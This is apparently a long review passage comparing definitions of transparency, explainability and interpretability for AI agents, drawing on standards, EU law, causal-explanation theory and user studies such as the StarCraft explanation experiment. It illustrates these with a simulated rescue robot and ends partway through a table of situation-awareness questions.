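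In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" for how a system works and how it produced a particular output, and "transparency" for how people design, test and govern it. A firefighter who asks who tested the robot's sensors is asking about transparency, and one who asks why it chose the kitchen is asking about interpretability. Mittelstadt's transparency therefore covers roughly what Verhagen and colleagues call outward elements, and leaves out the robot's goals and actions. Mittelstadt also warns that researchers often use "explanation" for a simpler model that imitates a complex one, whereas philosophers of science normally mean a statement of causes. He recommends treating the simpler model as a tool for arriving at such statements.

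The schemes agree more about causes. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 articles and found several that treat causality as a fundamental attribute of explainability. In these articles, an explanation should show people how a model's inputs lead to its predictions. Vilone and Longo add that the associations a model has learned need not be causal. If a hot pipe sets off the robot's person detector and this causes the robot to choose the kitchen, then "because my sensors show a person" is a correct causal explanation of the choice, even though nobody is there.

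### Levels based on situation awareness

Researchers who study operators of military robots have built their schemes on situation awareness instead. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, set out three levels of information:

1. The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
2. Its reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it took into account.
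3. Its projection of what will happen, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and how uncertain the forecast is.

At the first level, the rescue robot would show that it was at the front door and proposed to search the kitchen. At the second, it would add that it had detected two people there and that rubble blocked the shorter route. At the third, it might estimate that it had a 70% chance of reaching them within five minutes. Chen and colleagues count all of this as transparency, which they define by how well an interface helps an operator comprehend the agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. Adding reasons to a robot's messages can therefore increase its transparency under their definition, whereas in the 2021 framework it would increase only explainability.

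The levels borrow from the psychologist Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which each level builds on the one before, so people comprehend what they have perceived and project from what they have comprehended. Chen and colleagues depart from the theory because they think an operator can do without some of the information. When time is short, it may be enough to know what the agent proposes and what it expects to happen. A firefighter could approve a search after being told that the robot intends to enter the kitchen and is likely to get out again, without being told how it chose the room. The firefighter would still need to comprehend the situation, but could do so partly from other sources.

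Sanneman and Shah's three-level framework puts an agent's next action at a different level from Chen's model, although slides published by the National Academies on research derived from that model describe the two as similar. For Chen and colleagues, "I propose to search the kitchen" belongs to the first level, along with the agent's goals, and the third level is for consequences. For Sanneman and Shah, what the system might do next belongs to the third level. Two experiments could therefore both add "projection" but give their participants different information.

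A scheme with only two levels can accommodate projection because projection concerns time, while disclosure and causal explanation differ in whether the agent gives causal links. As Verhagen and colleagues point out, an agent can announce its next action with or without a reason. Likewise, the robot discloses a forecast of success by giving the 70%, and explains it by adding that the floor may not bear its weight. The 2021 list of functional elements doesn't mention forecasts or uncertainty, but a forecast is easy enough to treat as a belief about the future.

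It helps to distinguish the agent's projection from the person's. A firefighter who hears the robot's plan has received a projection, while one who knows that the robot goes wherever it detects people can make one, even if the radio link fails. Labelling a message "level three" can blur this difference, since the message may be useful only while the robot keeps sending it.

In a 2023 article on human-AI teams, Endsley separates transparency from explainability largely by when people receive the information and what it does for them. Transparency supports situation awareness as events unfold, and includes making the system understandable and predictable in the moment. Explanations usually give the logic behind a past action or recommendation, and mainly improve people's mental models. By this division, a display that showed the robot's detections as it turned toward the kitchen would count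 as transparency, even though it revealed the reason for the turn, while the same reason given in a debriefing would count as explainability. The division suits fast work, in which operators have no time to read explanations, but under it "transparent" and "explainable" no longer indicate whether somebody has learned why a system acted.

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* later extended Chen's model to cover information flowing both ways between people and agents, on the grounds that agents are turning from tools into teammates. A robot might need to know, for example, that its human partner is exhausted or has changed plans. The 2021 definitions cover only what people learn about the agent.

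The table shows the nearest equivalents in each scheme. The last column gives the difference most likely to mislead a reader who moves between schemes.

| Scheme | Nearest to being told what | Nearest to knowing why | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhagen and colleagues | Transparency, which makes an agent interpretable | Explainability, which makes it understandable | The other rows are comparisons with this one |
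| Turilli and Floridi | Transparency | Transparency about how the provider produced the information | Disclosed information must be true |
| Doran and colleagues | Comprehensible system | Truly explainable system | "Interpretable" means that users can study the mathematics |
| Ciatto and colleagues | No separate term | No separate term | Explaining makes something easier to interpret, whether or not it gives a reason |
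| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | No separate term | Explainability for the model's part, understandability for the result | "Transparent" means understandable without help |
| Rosenfeld and Richardson | No separate term | Interpretation for the system's part, explainability for the user's | "Transparent" requires a clear and faithful account of the logic |
| Mittelstadt | Transparency, for facts about design and governance only | Interpretability | The words divide by subject |
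| Chen and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 2 | "Transparency" covers reasons and forecasts too |
| Sanneman and Shah | Perception | Comprehension | Projection may come with or without a reason |

### Standards and law

Official documents add further meanings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, in 2023. In this guide, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made the decision and what this means to the user. "Interpretable" therefore implies that the user can know why, whereas in the 2021 framework it means that the user does not yet know why. A fire brigade that used the American definition could ask for an interpretable robot and receive one that never gave a reason, because the supplier had correctly followed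 Verhagen's definition.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineers' professional association, uses "transparency" very broadly. It grades autonomous systems from 0 to 5, with separate scales for groups such as users, the general public and accident investigators. For users, the lower grades call for documentation and training material. At higher grades, users must be able to ask the system why it has just done something and, higher still, what it would do in a situation they describe. A robot that only announced its actions would get a low grade on this scale. The separate scales fit the view of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues that clarity depends on the audience.

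In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) compared research on explainable AI with European data protection law and the draft of the EU's AI Act. They found that researchers tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm and as worth having for itself, while the law treats it as a means to other ends, especially accountability. A trustworthy system gives its user good reasons to accept an output as correct, they write, while an accountable one allows people to assign blame when the output is wrong. After a failed rescue, an investigator might need to know who had approved the robot's training data, but knowing this would not have helped the firefighter at the kitchen door. Turilli and Floridi had made a similar argument about companies, describing transparency as a condition that can help or harm ethical principles rather than as a principle itself.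 Access to medical records, for instance, may speed up life-saving research but also expose patients to fraud.

The final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, contains both disclosure duties and explanation duties, owed to different people. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, capabilities and limitations, most of which are outward elements in the 2021 vocabulary. Another article gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases certain decisions about them on a high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

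Software that prioritizes emergency calls is one of the high-risk uses. The fire service would receive the instructions, and a caller seriously affected by a decision might be entitled to the explanation. The caller could learn that the software ranked the call as minor and that a dispatcher followed the ranking. It is less clear that the article entitles the caller to know why the software gave the call that rank.

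The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, goes further on this point for fully automated decisions, entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Gyevnar and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Some legal scholars feared that organisations could justify poor automated decisions with explanations that nobody could use to challenge them. Others thought the right to contest a decision should determine what an explanation must contain. When Gyevnar and colleagues wrote, no court had yet interpreted the right in this respect.

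In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what a person must be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because an automated credit check suggested that she could not afford it. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data. A complex formula or algorithm would not be enough on its own. The Court said it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company that ran the check believes the information includes trade secrets, it must submit them to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

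In the 2021 vocabulary, the Court found disclosure insufficient. The formula might contain every dependency that mattered, but the customer could not have used it to learn what had counted against her. Following the Court's suggestion about different data would give her something close to causal explanation, because it would show how the result depended on the facts about her. The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible reason that had no part in the decision, which the 2021 definition of explainability does not explicitly do. The ruling concerns a person who has time to read an account and may wish to dispute a decision, so it is a poor guide to how much a robot should tell a firefighter in a burning building.

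### Is usage converging?

Verhagen's group used the 2021 definitions in a 2022 paper on interdependence, which treats "transparent" and "explainable" as names for two communication styles that an experimenter can switch on and off. This use needs only the active half of the framework and avoids the difficult question of when a person counts as understanding an agent. In 2025, *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration* rejected the requirement that transparency come before explainability.

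Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, state that no universally applicable definition exists and try to supply one for systems that explain themselves. They begin with the terms of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, extended from AI to software in general, and combine them with four earlier definitions from software requirements engineering. Some of these definitions require an explanation to make a person understand, while another requires it only to contribute to understanding. Leue and colleagues choose the weaker condition because people often need several exchanges before they understand something.

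They define an explanation as information that helps a person understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. The person represents a target group, such as maintenance workers. They also allow one system to explain another. In their example, Bob gives up on getting a coffee from a smart machine, and an app on his phone later tells him that the machine was being cleaned. A system is self-explainable only if it provides the explanation itself. The 2021 framework doesn't make this distinction because it assumes that the robot explains itself.

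After working through two invented traffic scenarios, Leue and colleagues tighten the definition to require that the information be provably correct and that its contribution to understanding be measurable. This rules out the false reason that is reproducible but misleading. It also makes whether a message is an explanation depend partly on its effect, which the 2021 framework treated separately. If the firefighter was not listening, "because two people are trapped there" would not count as an explanation. The demand for proof may be too strong for a robot in a ruin. It might be possible to prove that its software had registered two detections, but hardly that there were two people in the kitchen. Leue and colleagues concede that models of a system's surroundings involve idealisations and cannot be completely correct.

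The scenarios also show that "explanation" still has a broad meaning. In one, the driver of an emergency vehicle asks a traffic system how to cross a busy junction and receives a route, with live pictures of the junction so that he can check it. Leue and colleagues count this as an explanation. In the 2021 framework, the route and pictures would be disclosure unless the system also gave the reason for choosing that route.

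*GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying methods of explainable AI, is closer to the 2021 framework in separating the person who gives an account from the person who receives it. It defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make something understandable, with reasons or causes where the evidence warrants them. By this definition, as for Verhagen and colleagues, an account can be an explanation even if the recipient doesn't understand it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) takes the opposite view and defines explainability as insights that lead to understanding. *GFGE* also applies its terms to acts and does not use them to sort systems into classes. An analyst may interpret a model before explaining it, and the recipient then interprets the explanation. This sequence is harder to describe with the three classes of the 2021 framework.

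Outside technical research, many authors do not separate these words. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers on the ethics of AI in emergency medicine, 29 of which discussed transparency, explainability, interpretability or explicability. It found that these papers did not clearly distinguish the terms and used them all for the same concern, whether practitioners and patients can understand well enough how decisions are made. Most of the 33 papers were reviews or theoretical pieces that touched on many issues briefly, so they are weak evidence of how specialists write, but better evidence of what doctors and ethicists are likely to read.

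Even with a shared vocabulary, an emergency doctor would still have to decide how much explanation to ask for. Lim and colleagues suggest that practitioners under time pressure may want only information that changes what they do next. An AI system might use a patient's hair colour as a stand-in for something else that predicts the outcome. A complete explanation would include hair colour, but the doctor couldn't act on it.

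## What must a person know to understand why an agent acts?

In the 2021 framework, understanding an agent means knowing how its elements depend on one another, but dependence can mean several things. Suppose a robot asks its human partner to make a decision whenever a burning building is very hot. It might be reacting to the heat, or to the time, since buildings get hot late in a fire. Both explanations fit everything the partner has seen, but they lead to different predictions about what the robot will do after someone cools the building.

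### Causes as things one could change

*Causation and manipulability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) describes a family of philosophical theories that treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". Their defenders usually gave human action a central role. Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward use the broader idea of an intervention, a change to one factor that affects the outcome only through that factor. The change can come from a person or from an event such as a falling beam. In this interventionist account, X is a cause of a decision if changing X alone would change the decision.

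An explanation should do more than name a cause. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) argues that it must show how the outcome would have differed under different conditions, a pattern called counterfactual dependence. A person who grasps this pattern can answer questions about cases that nobody has described to them.

Critics call the account circular, a charge that *Causation and Manipulability* examines at length. To know that someone has changed X "alone", we must already know that the change did not affect the decision by another route, which is itself a causal claim. This is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to define causation in non-causal terms, but Pearl does not try to do this. The circularity matters less to an engineer, who can change the temperature in a simulator, hold everything else fixed and see whether the robot behaves differently.

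The three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation are questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Questions about association concern what one observation indicates about another, such as how likely the robot is to ask for a decision if the building is hot. An example of a question about intervention is what the robot will do if a crew cools the building. Counterfactual questions concern how a particular past case would have gone under different conditions. If the robot asked for a decision a minute ago, a counterfactual question is whether it would have asked had the building been cool.

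### One decision in numbers

An agent in Verhagen's 2026 thesis is simple enough to show the differences between these questions. It searches a simulated burning office building under a person's supervision. When it finds a critically injured victim, somebody must decide whether to send in a firefighter. The agent scores how morally sensitive this decision is, and hands the decision to the person if the score is above a threshold. (A later section reports what happened when people worked with it.) The score is:

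M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

R is the number of minutes until the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With 40 minutes left, a hot building and a distant victim, M is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47. If the building were cool, M would be 2.56.

Verhagen built two versions of the agent. The cautious version hands over any decision that scores above 3.5, and the more autonomous one only those above 5.0. The cautious version would therefore hand over the decision at 4.47 and keep it at 2.56, so the temperature is a cause of what it does. The autonomous version would keep the decision either way, even though cooling the building lowers its score by the same 1.91. With 25 minutes left, the scores would be 5.22 and 3.31, and cooling the building would change who decides in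 both versions. The same feature can therefore be a cause of the decision in one case and not in another, even though the equation has not changed.

A structural model sets out such dependencies in full. It divides variables into external ones, whose values it takes as given, and internal ones, whose values it calculates. In the notation of Pearl and his fellow computer scientist Joseph Halpern, the model is a pair (S, F), where S lists the variables and their possible values and F contains one equation for each internal variable. For Verhagen's agent, we could write:

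T := f(R, E)

M := 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

H := 1 if M > c, otherwise 0

H is 1 if the agent hands over the decision, c is its threshold, and E is the share of the fires it has put out. The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the reverse. Less time before the roof collapses raises the score, but setting a higher score by hand would not make the roof collapse sooner.

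The first equation represents the simulation's rule that the temperature rises above the safety threshold when 50 minutes are left, and comes back down at 25 minutes if the agent has put out more than 80% of the fires. The simulation's label for the lower temperature is "close to" the threshold, which we count as below it. To find the effect of intervening on temperature, we replace this equation with T = 0 or T = 1 and leave the others unchanged.

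Someone who only watches the cautious version sees the agent keep every decision of this kind while more than 50 minutes are left and the building is cool. After that, the building is hot and the agent hands these decisions over. "It reacts to heat" and "it reacts to the last 50 minutes" both fit the observations almost perfectly. With a distant victim, the score rises from 1.56 at 60 minutes to 4.47 at 40 minutes. Heat accounts for 1.91 of the 2.91 increase and the lost 20 minutes for the other 1.00, but the observer could not learn this split by watching during this period, however long they watched.

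Putting out the fires would reveal more. If enough of them are out at 25 minutes, the temperature drops and the agent goes back to making these decisions itself, although time is still running out, so heat must matter. At 21 minutes the score reaches 3.51 and the agent hands the decisions over again, although the building is still cool, so time must matter too. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a paper on how people learn causes, describes intervening and observing the result as a much easier way to learn than passive observation. A firefighter who has experimented with a robot in training may therefore understand it better than one who has watched it for longer.

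To answer a counterfactual question, a person also uses what happened in the actual case. Suppose the display omits the victim's distance from the fire, and the agent reports a score of 3.99 with 40 minutes left in a hot building. The score would have been 4.47 if the victim were far from the fire, so the victim must be close. If the building had been cool and the victim just as close, the score would have been 2.08. Without the reported score, the person could have narrowed the answer only to 2.08 or 2.56.

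### The same equation, two uses

To set the numbers in the equation, Verhagen asked 54 participants to rate the moral sensitivity of situations that differed in features such as temperature and time. Their answers yielded 1,153 data points across four kinds of decision, and Verhagen fitted a separate equation for each kind.

The equation summarises how those people's ratings varied with the features, but it does not show how anyone arrived at a rating. One participant may have pictured a firefighter being burned, and another may have followed a rule learned at work. The agent calculates its score using only the equation. If we change T, the score changes because of the equation, so the equation gives causes of the agent's decision even if it describes human judgement badly.

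The equation describes human judgement badly in places. At the start of the simulation, with 150 minutes left, a cool building and a distant victim, it produces −2.94, a rating nobody could have given on a scale meant to run from zero to six. The agent will still compare this result with its threshold and keep the decision, as the equation predicts.

### What four people could predict

Four hypothetical people have just seen the cautious version hand over a decision with 40 minutes left, in a hot building, with the victim far from the fire. Each knows something different about the agent. The table shows what each could predict about two new cases in which the victim is again far from the fire.

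| What the person knows | Cool building, 40 minutes left (the agent keeps the decision) | Cool building, 20 minutes left (the agent hands it over) |
|---|---|---|
| The decision only | Can only guess | Can only guess |
| The decision and the list of three features | Knows that temperature could matter, but not how much | Knows that temperature and time could both matter, but not which will win |
| "I am leaving this to you because the building is too hot" | Predicts correctly that the agent will keep the decision | Will probably predict, wrongly, that the agent will keep the decision |
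| The equation and the threshold | Calculates 2.56 and predicts correctly | Calculates 3.56 and predicts correctly |

The list of features is more useful than the table suggests, because people can see from it what they can ignore. For example, the number of victims and how fast the smoke is spreading are among the six features on the agent's display, but neither affects this decision. However, the list doesn't show whether each feature raises or lowers the score. In the equation, a victim's closeness to the fire lowers it by 0.48, whereas many people would probably expect closeness to make the decision more sensitive.

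The person who heard the "because" sentence does better than the first two people in one case but may do worse in the other. The sentence was true, since a cooler building would have changed the decision at 40 minutes, but it is a mistake to treat it as a rule for all times. Someone who knew only the list might have hesitated.

Without the threshold, a person could use the equation to calculate every score correctly and still not know who would decide. People are also unlikely to do this arithmetic in a burning building, but they can know the same dependencies in a simpler form. With a distant victim, the cautious version hands over the decision during roughly the last hour if the building is hot, and during the last 21 minutes if it is cool. If the victim is close to the fire, both periods begin about ten minutes later. A firefighter who remembered these two sentences would predict nearly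 every decision correctly without having seen the equation.

### Compared with what?

When a firefighter asks why the robot chose the kitchen rather than the basement, philosophers call the kitchen the fact and the basement the foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. This is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

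The same thing can happen with Verhagen's agent. "Because the building is too hot" explains why the cautious version handed over a decision that it would have kept in a cool building, but not why it handed over a decision that the autonomous version would have kept. The building is equally hot for both versions, but their thresholds differ. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) makes the general point that causes that explain a fact relative to one foil will usually not explain it relative to another.

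*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) describes a related distinction by the philosopher Germund Hesslow. The determining causes of an event are all the conditions that contributed to it, often many. The explanatory causes are the few that somebody selects because they explain the difference of interest. For the decision at 40 minutes, the determining causes include the temperature, the time, the distance, the threshold and the fact that the agent found a victim at all, which is more than a firefighter outside the building wants to hear.

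Selecting causes also makes explanations easier to produce. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that someone answering a contrastive question needs to know only what differs between the fact and the foil, not every cause of the event. But the listener then learns about only one difference. To predict the cautious version's behaviour in general, the firefighter would need answers to several such questions, or an answer that also mentioned time.

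An explanation that is correct about an agent's score may be wrong about its decision. With 20 minutes left in a hot building, the score is 5.47, and the cautious version hands over the decision. Cooling the building would lower the score to 3.56, which is still above the threshold. "Because it is too hot" therefore explains why the score is so high, but fails the interventionist test as an explanation of who decides. The listener needs to know which of the two the agent is explaining.

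A contrastive explanation tells the firefighter why the agent handed over the decision instead of keeping it. A counterfactual explanation is slightly different because it tells the firefighter what would have led the agent to keep the decision, for example, "I would have decided myself if the building had been cooler." Counterfactual explanations are often more useful to someone who can still do something about the fire.

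*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* also reports the view that some "why" questions have no foil. On this view, they are about a plain fact, and answering them means following an unbroken causal chain through time. For example, an investigator writing up a failed rescue may want the chain from the first sensor reading to the last order.

### Reasons and causes

People explain deliberate actions differently from accidents. If a firefighter leaves a building, we might say she thought the roof was about to fall. If she trips on the way out, we might say the floor was wet. The psychologist Bertram Malle calls the first kind of explanation a reason, meaning a belief or desire the person acted on. The wet floor is a cause that played no part in any choice. Malle also recognises explanations that cite the background to someone's reasons, such as the firefighter's training, which may be why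 she was watching the roof.

Reasons can be causes in the interventionist sense. If changing the firefighter's belief about the roof would have kept her inside, the belief was a cause of her leaving, whether or not the roof was unsafe. The same applies to an agent's beliefs. If a robot goes to the kitchen because a hot pipe set off its person detector, removing the false detection would change its choice, even though nobody is in the kitchen.

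Different people need different parts of the explanation. The firefighter beside the robot can predict its next decision if she knows its reason, even if that reason rests on a false belief. To judge whether to follow the robot, she also has to know whether the belief is true. A technician would want to know that the hot pipe caused the false belief, even though the robot never took the pipe into account.

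The choice of threshold is background information. Verhagen asked survey participants how comfortable they would be with an agent making each decision, and found that their comfort turned negative at a sensitivity of about 4.2. The thresholds of 3.5 and 5.0 lie roughly the same distance on either side of this point. This explains the researchers' reasons for choosing the thresholds, not the agents' reasons for acting. It would count as an outward element in the 2021 framework.

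### Learning how a device's parts connect

Experiments with a much simpler machine show what people gain from knowing how its parts depend on one another. The psychologists Kieras and Bovair described the main experiment in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, a 1983 technical report that they published as a journal article in 1984. They built a control panel with switches, buttons and indicator lights, and asked 40 people to learn ten procedures for making one of the lights flash, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

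Half the participants learned the procedures by rote. The other half first learned how the device worked, with the help of a *Star Trek* story in which the panel controlled a starship's weapon. Power flowed from the ship through an energy booster into two accumulators, then to the weapon from whichever accumulator the user selected. This group studied a diagram of these connections and had to pass a quiz on it. Both groups then received identical training in the procedures.

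The group with the diagram took an average of 194 seconds to learn each procedure, compared with 270 seconds for the rote group. A week later, the diagram group used a correct procedure 79% of the time and the rote group 71%. The difference was larger when a procedure could be shortened. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately included unnecessary steps in four of the procedures, such as trying to fire the weapon even when an unlit indicator showed that the booster had failed. After a week, the diagram group took a shortcut in 48% of the cases that allowed one, and the rote group in 16%. Nobody had taught either group the shortcuts, so the diagram probably helped people work out which steps had no effect.

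Learning the diagram took 1,141 seconds on average and saved only about 760 seconds of training. It also made participants more likely to decide that the device was beyond repair without pressing the firing button, a mistake that accounted for 28% of their errors but only 5% of the rote group's. Most people in both groups missed one useful inference. If the light for the main accumulator was on and the weapon still did not fire, the weapon itself must have failed, so switching to the other accumulator was pointless. About 80% of the diagram group and 90% of the rote group tried it anyway.

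In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five with the diagram took an average of 7.4 actions to fire the weapon for the first time; the minimum with the main accumulator was seven. Four of the other five first discovered the procedure for the secondary accumulator, which required only five actions, but they took an average of 26 to find it. When the device began to malfunction, the people without the diagram tended to call it random, and some suspected the experimenters of changing the rules, although the device followed the same rules for everyone.

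By their final attempts, however, the two groups needed almost the same number of actions (8.2 without the diagram and 8.4 with it). The people without the diagram had learned by trial and error to operate the device about as efficiently, though it took them longer. This fits Kieras and Bovair's view that knowing how a device works helps only if people have to infer what to do. Their example is the telephone, which almost everybody can use though hardly anybody knows how it works. A firefighter who always does the same job with the same robot may likewise not need to know how it works until something breaks.

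*A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) reports a further experiment that tested which part of the *Star Trek* lesson had helped. Thirty people tried to work out how to operate the device in ten situations. Two groups learned which controls and components lay on which paths of power, one with the story and one without it. Both groups needed an average of 6.3 actions per situation. Another group learned the invented physics of the weapon, including its antimatter power source, and took a quiz on it, but learned nothing about the controls. They needed 17.7 actions. People who learned nothing about the device needed 24.3. With five people in each of these last two groups, the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

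The physics group had learned a lot about the device, including some of its causal principles, but they did not know how those principles related to anything they could press or turn. Similarly, someone could know how a robot's heat sensor works and how developers trained the robot, and still not know what would make it leave a room.

A control panel is only a rough stand-in for an agent, since it has no goals and does nothing until someone touches it. Its parts also connect in a fixed way that a one-page diagram can show.

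### Explaining an agent that plays a game

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) tested causal explanations of an agent that chooses its own actions. The agent had learned by trial and error to play a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train soldiers and attack opponents. The program that chose its actions contained no list of reasons, so the researchers built a structural model alongside it.

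They drew the arrows of the model by hand. The arrows connect nine features of the game, such as the numbers of workers, supply depots and destroyed enemy units, and each arrow belongs to one of the agent's four actions. The program estimated the equations from the agent's experience as it learned to play. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the agent's goals. It reports only the first and last links of long chains to avoid overwhelming people.

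To answer a "why not" question, the program compares the chain for the action the agent chose with the chain for the action the person asked about. In one example, a person asks why the agent did not build barracks. The program answers that a supply depot is more desirable because the agent will then have more depots, and its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The agent had one depot and, according to the model, would have built barracks if it had had three. This comparison underlies the answer and is more informative, but the message left out the number three, so the person could not see what had to change.

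Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and split them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five clips of the agent playing. One group received no explanations. Another received statements about single effects, for example that an action was likely to increase a certain feature. The other two received causal explanations, either short or more detailed, with a diagram of the relevant part of the model. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They scored two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know", for a maximum of 16.

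| Group | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations, shorter | 10.90 |
| Causal explanations, detailed | 10.20 |
| Statements about single effects | 8.97 |
| No explanations | 8.53 |

The shorter causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than either single effects or no explanations. People who received them predicted about five and a half of the eight actions correctly, compared with just over four in the group without explanations. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored eight points, so the gain is real, but these participants were not experts on the agent. The detailed explanations did not lead to significantly better results than any of the alternatives.

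Participants could solve half of the prediction tasks with a causal chain they had already seen. The other half required them to combine chains from different clips, and they did slightly worse on these. Participants who received the shorter causal explanations also found them more complete and satisfying than the single-effect group found theirs. They did not report significantly more trust in the agent, but Madumal and colleagues concede that this may be because the agent played poorly.

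The experiment does not isolate the value of causal links. A statement that an action will increase some feature is already causal. The longer explanations added the agent's goals and a comparison with other actions, and either could have produced the improvement. No group received the same facts without the links, which is the comparison the 2021 framework would need.

More fundamentally, the model describes how the agent's actions affect the game, not how the agent chooses them. Its arrows show that building a depot leads to more depots and eventually to more destroyed enemies, but not that the agent built the depot for that purpose. Madumal and colleagues tested the model by using it to predict the agent's actions. Its predictions were right up to 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, but only about 57% of the time in a simulation of a two-legged walking robot. High accuracy makes the explanation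 more believable, but a model can predict a choice without including the process that produced it. Verhagen's equation does not have this problem because the agent uses it to decide.

Drawing the arrows by hand also limits the method to games that somebody already understands. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists later projects that learn the arrows from data. In *CausalXRL*, one of the newest such projects, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) object that Madumal's arrows may tell people little more than they can already see. In a strategy game, an arrow from soldiers to the enemy's base will appear whenever soldiers are attacking the base, because attacking is all they can do. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for links between broader features, such as how many units of each type each side has. Their program estimates how much changing one feature would change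 another, allowing for all the rest, and draws an arrow only if the effect is reasonably certain not to be zero.

Experts still have to choose the features, and the estimates are correct only if no important feature is missing. If someone applied the method to Verhagen's cautious agent but left out the time until collapse, they would compare the cool building at 60 minutes with the hot one at 40 and attribute the whole difference of 2.91 to heat.

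## How can one tell whether a person understands an agent?

A person who says "I understand this robot" may know why it acts, know only what it is doing, or be wrong about both. Researchers have four main ways to find out: ask people how well they understand the agent, stop a task and quiz them on it, have them predict the agent's next action, or ask what the agent would do if something were different. These methods measure different kinds of knowledge, so an experimenter who chooses the wrong one can miss what an explanation taught people or conclude that it taught them something it didn't.

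### Asking people directly

Questionnaires are the easiest measure to use. In a 2022 experiment with a simulated rescue robot called RescueBot, Verhagen and colleagues used the Perceived System Understanding Questionnaire, in which people rate how explainable, understandable and predictable the robot seems. The score is the average of eight items, each rated on a seven-point scale. Someone who had followed the robot's movements closely, or who was merely overconfident, could score as high as someone who knew its rules.

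Some studies rely on self-reports alone. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, who each rated a system they had used. People who said their system explained itself also tended to say they understood it (a standardised coefficient of 0.349, where 0 means no association). Those who said they understood it tended to trust it more (0.388). The study used participants' own estimates even for "trust calibration", the match between a person's trust and the system's performance.

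Rehman states that the survey did not test comprehension and that users may overestimate their own. The results fit the idea that explanations teach people how a system works, but they would look much the same if explanations only made people feel well informed, or if people who liked a system rated it highly on everything. A survey of this kind can show how impressions correlate, but not that anybody learned why a system acts.

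### Freezing the task

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988, tests what people know by interrupting them. The original covers everything a person needs to know about a situation. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, adapted the approach to AI systems, so that the questions concern only the system's behaviour. It works as follows:

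1. Researchers list what the person needs to know about the agent. They start from the person's goals, work out which decisions each goal involves, and note the information each decision requires. A firefighter deciding which room to enter, for example, needs to know which rooms the robot has searched.
2. They turn the list into questions with checkable answers about what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do.
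3. The person works with the agent in a simulation. At a moment the person can't foresee, the experimenter stops it and hides the screen.
4. The person answers from memory.
5. The experimenter compares the answers with what was true in the simulation and counts the correct ones.

Verhagen and colleagues stopped each task twice, first at a random point between two and three minutes in, and again 90 to 120 seconds later. They asked eight questions each time, nearly all with five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. Participants had already seen the questions in a practice round, which may have taught them what to watch for.

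Interrupting people during a task also increases stress and the likelihood of failure, according to evidence cited by Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. They therefore measured awareness in one experiment and team performance in another, with different designs. This kept the interruptions from affecting the performance results, but it meant they could not check whether the people who understood the robot best also worked with it best.

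### "What" questions and "why" questions

Whether SAGAT can detect causal knowledge depends on its questions. The table classifies the four sample questions that Verhagen and colleagues proposed in 2021 and the eleven that Verhagen and colleagues asked in 2022, with similar ones combined and some shortened.

| Question | Year | Type | What a person needs to answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the agent doing now? | 2021, 2022 | What | To have seen or heard the current action |
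| What will it do, or which room will it search, next? | 2021, 2022 | What | To have heard the plan, or to know the agent's rule |
| Where is it, where has it searched, and whom has it found or rescued? | 2022 | What | To remember events |
| Which victims can it not carry or identify? | 2022 | What | To have heard or inferred a limitation |
| Why is it going to search the kitchen? | 2021 | Why | To have heard or inferred the reason |
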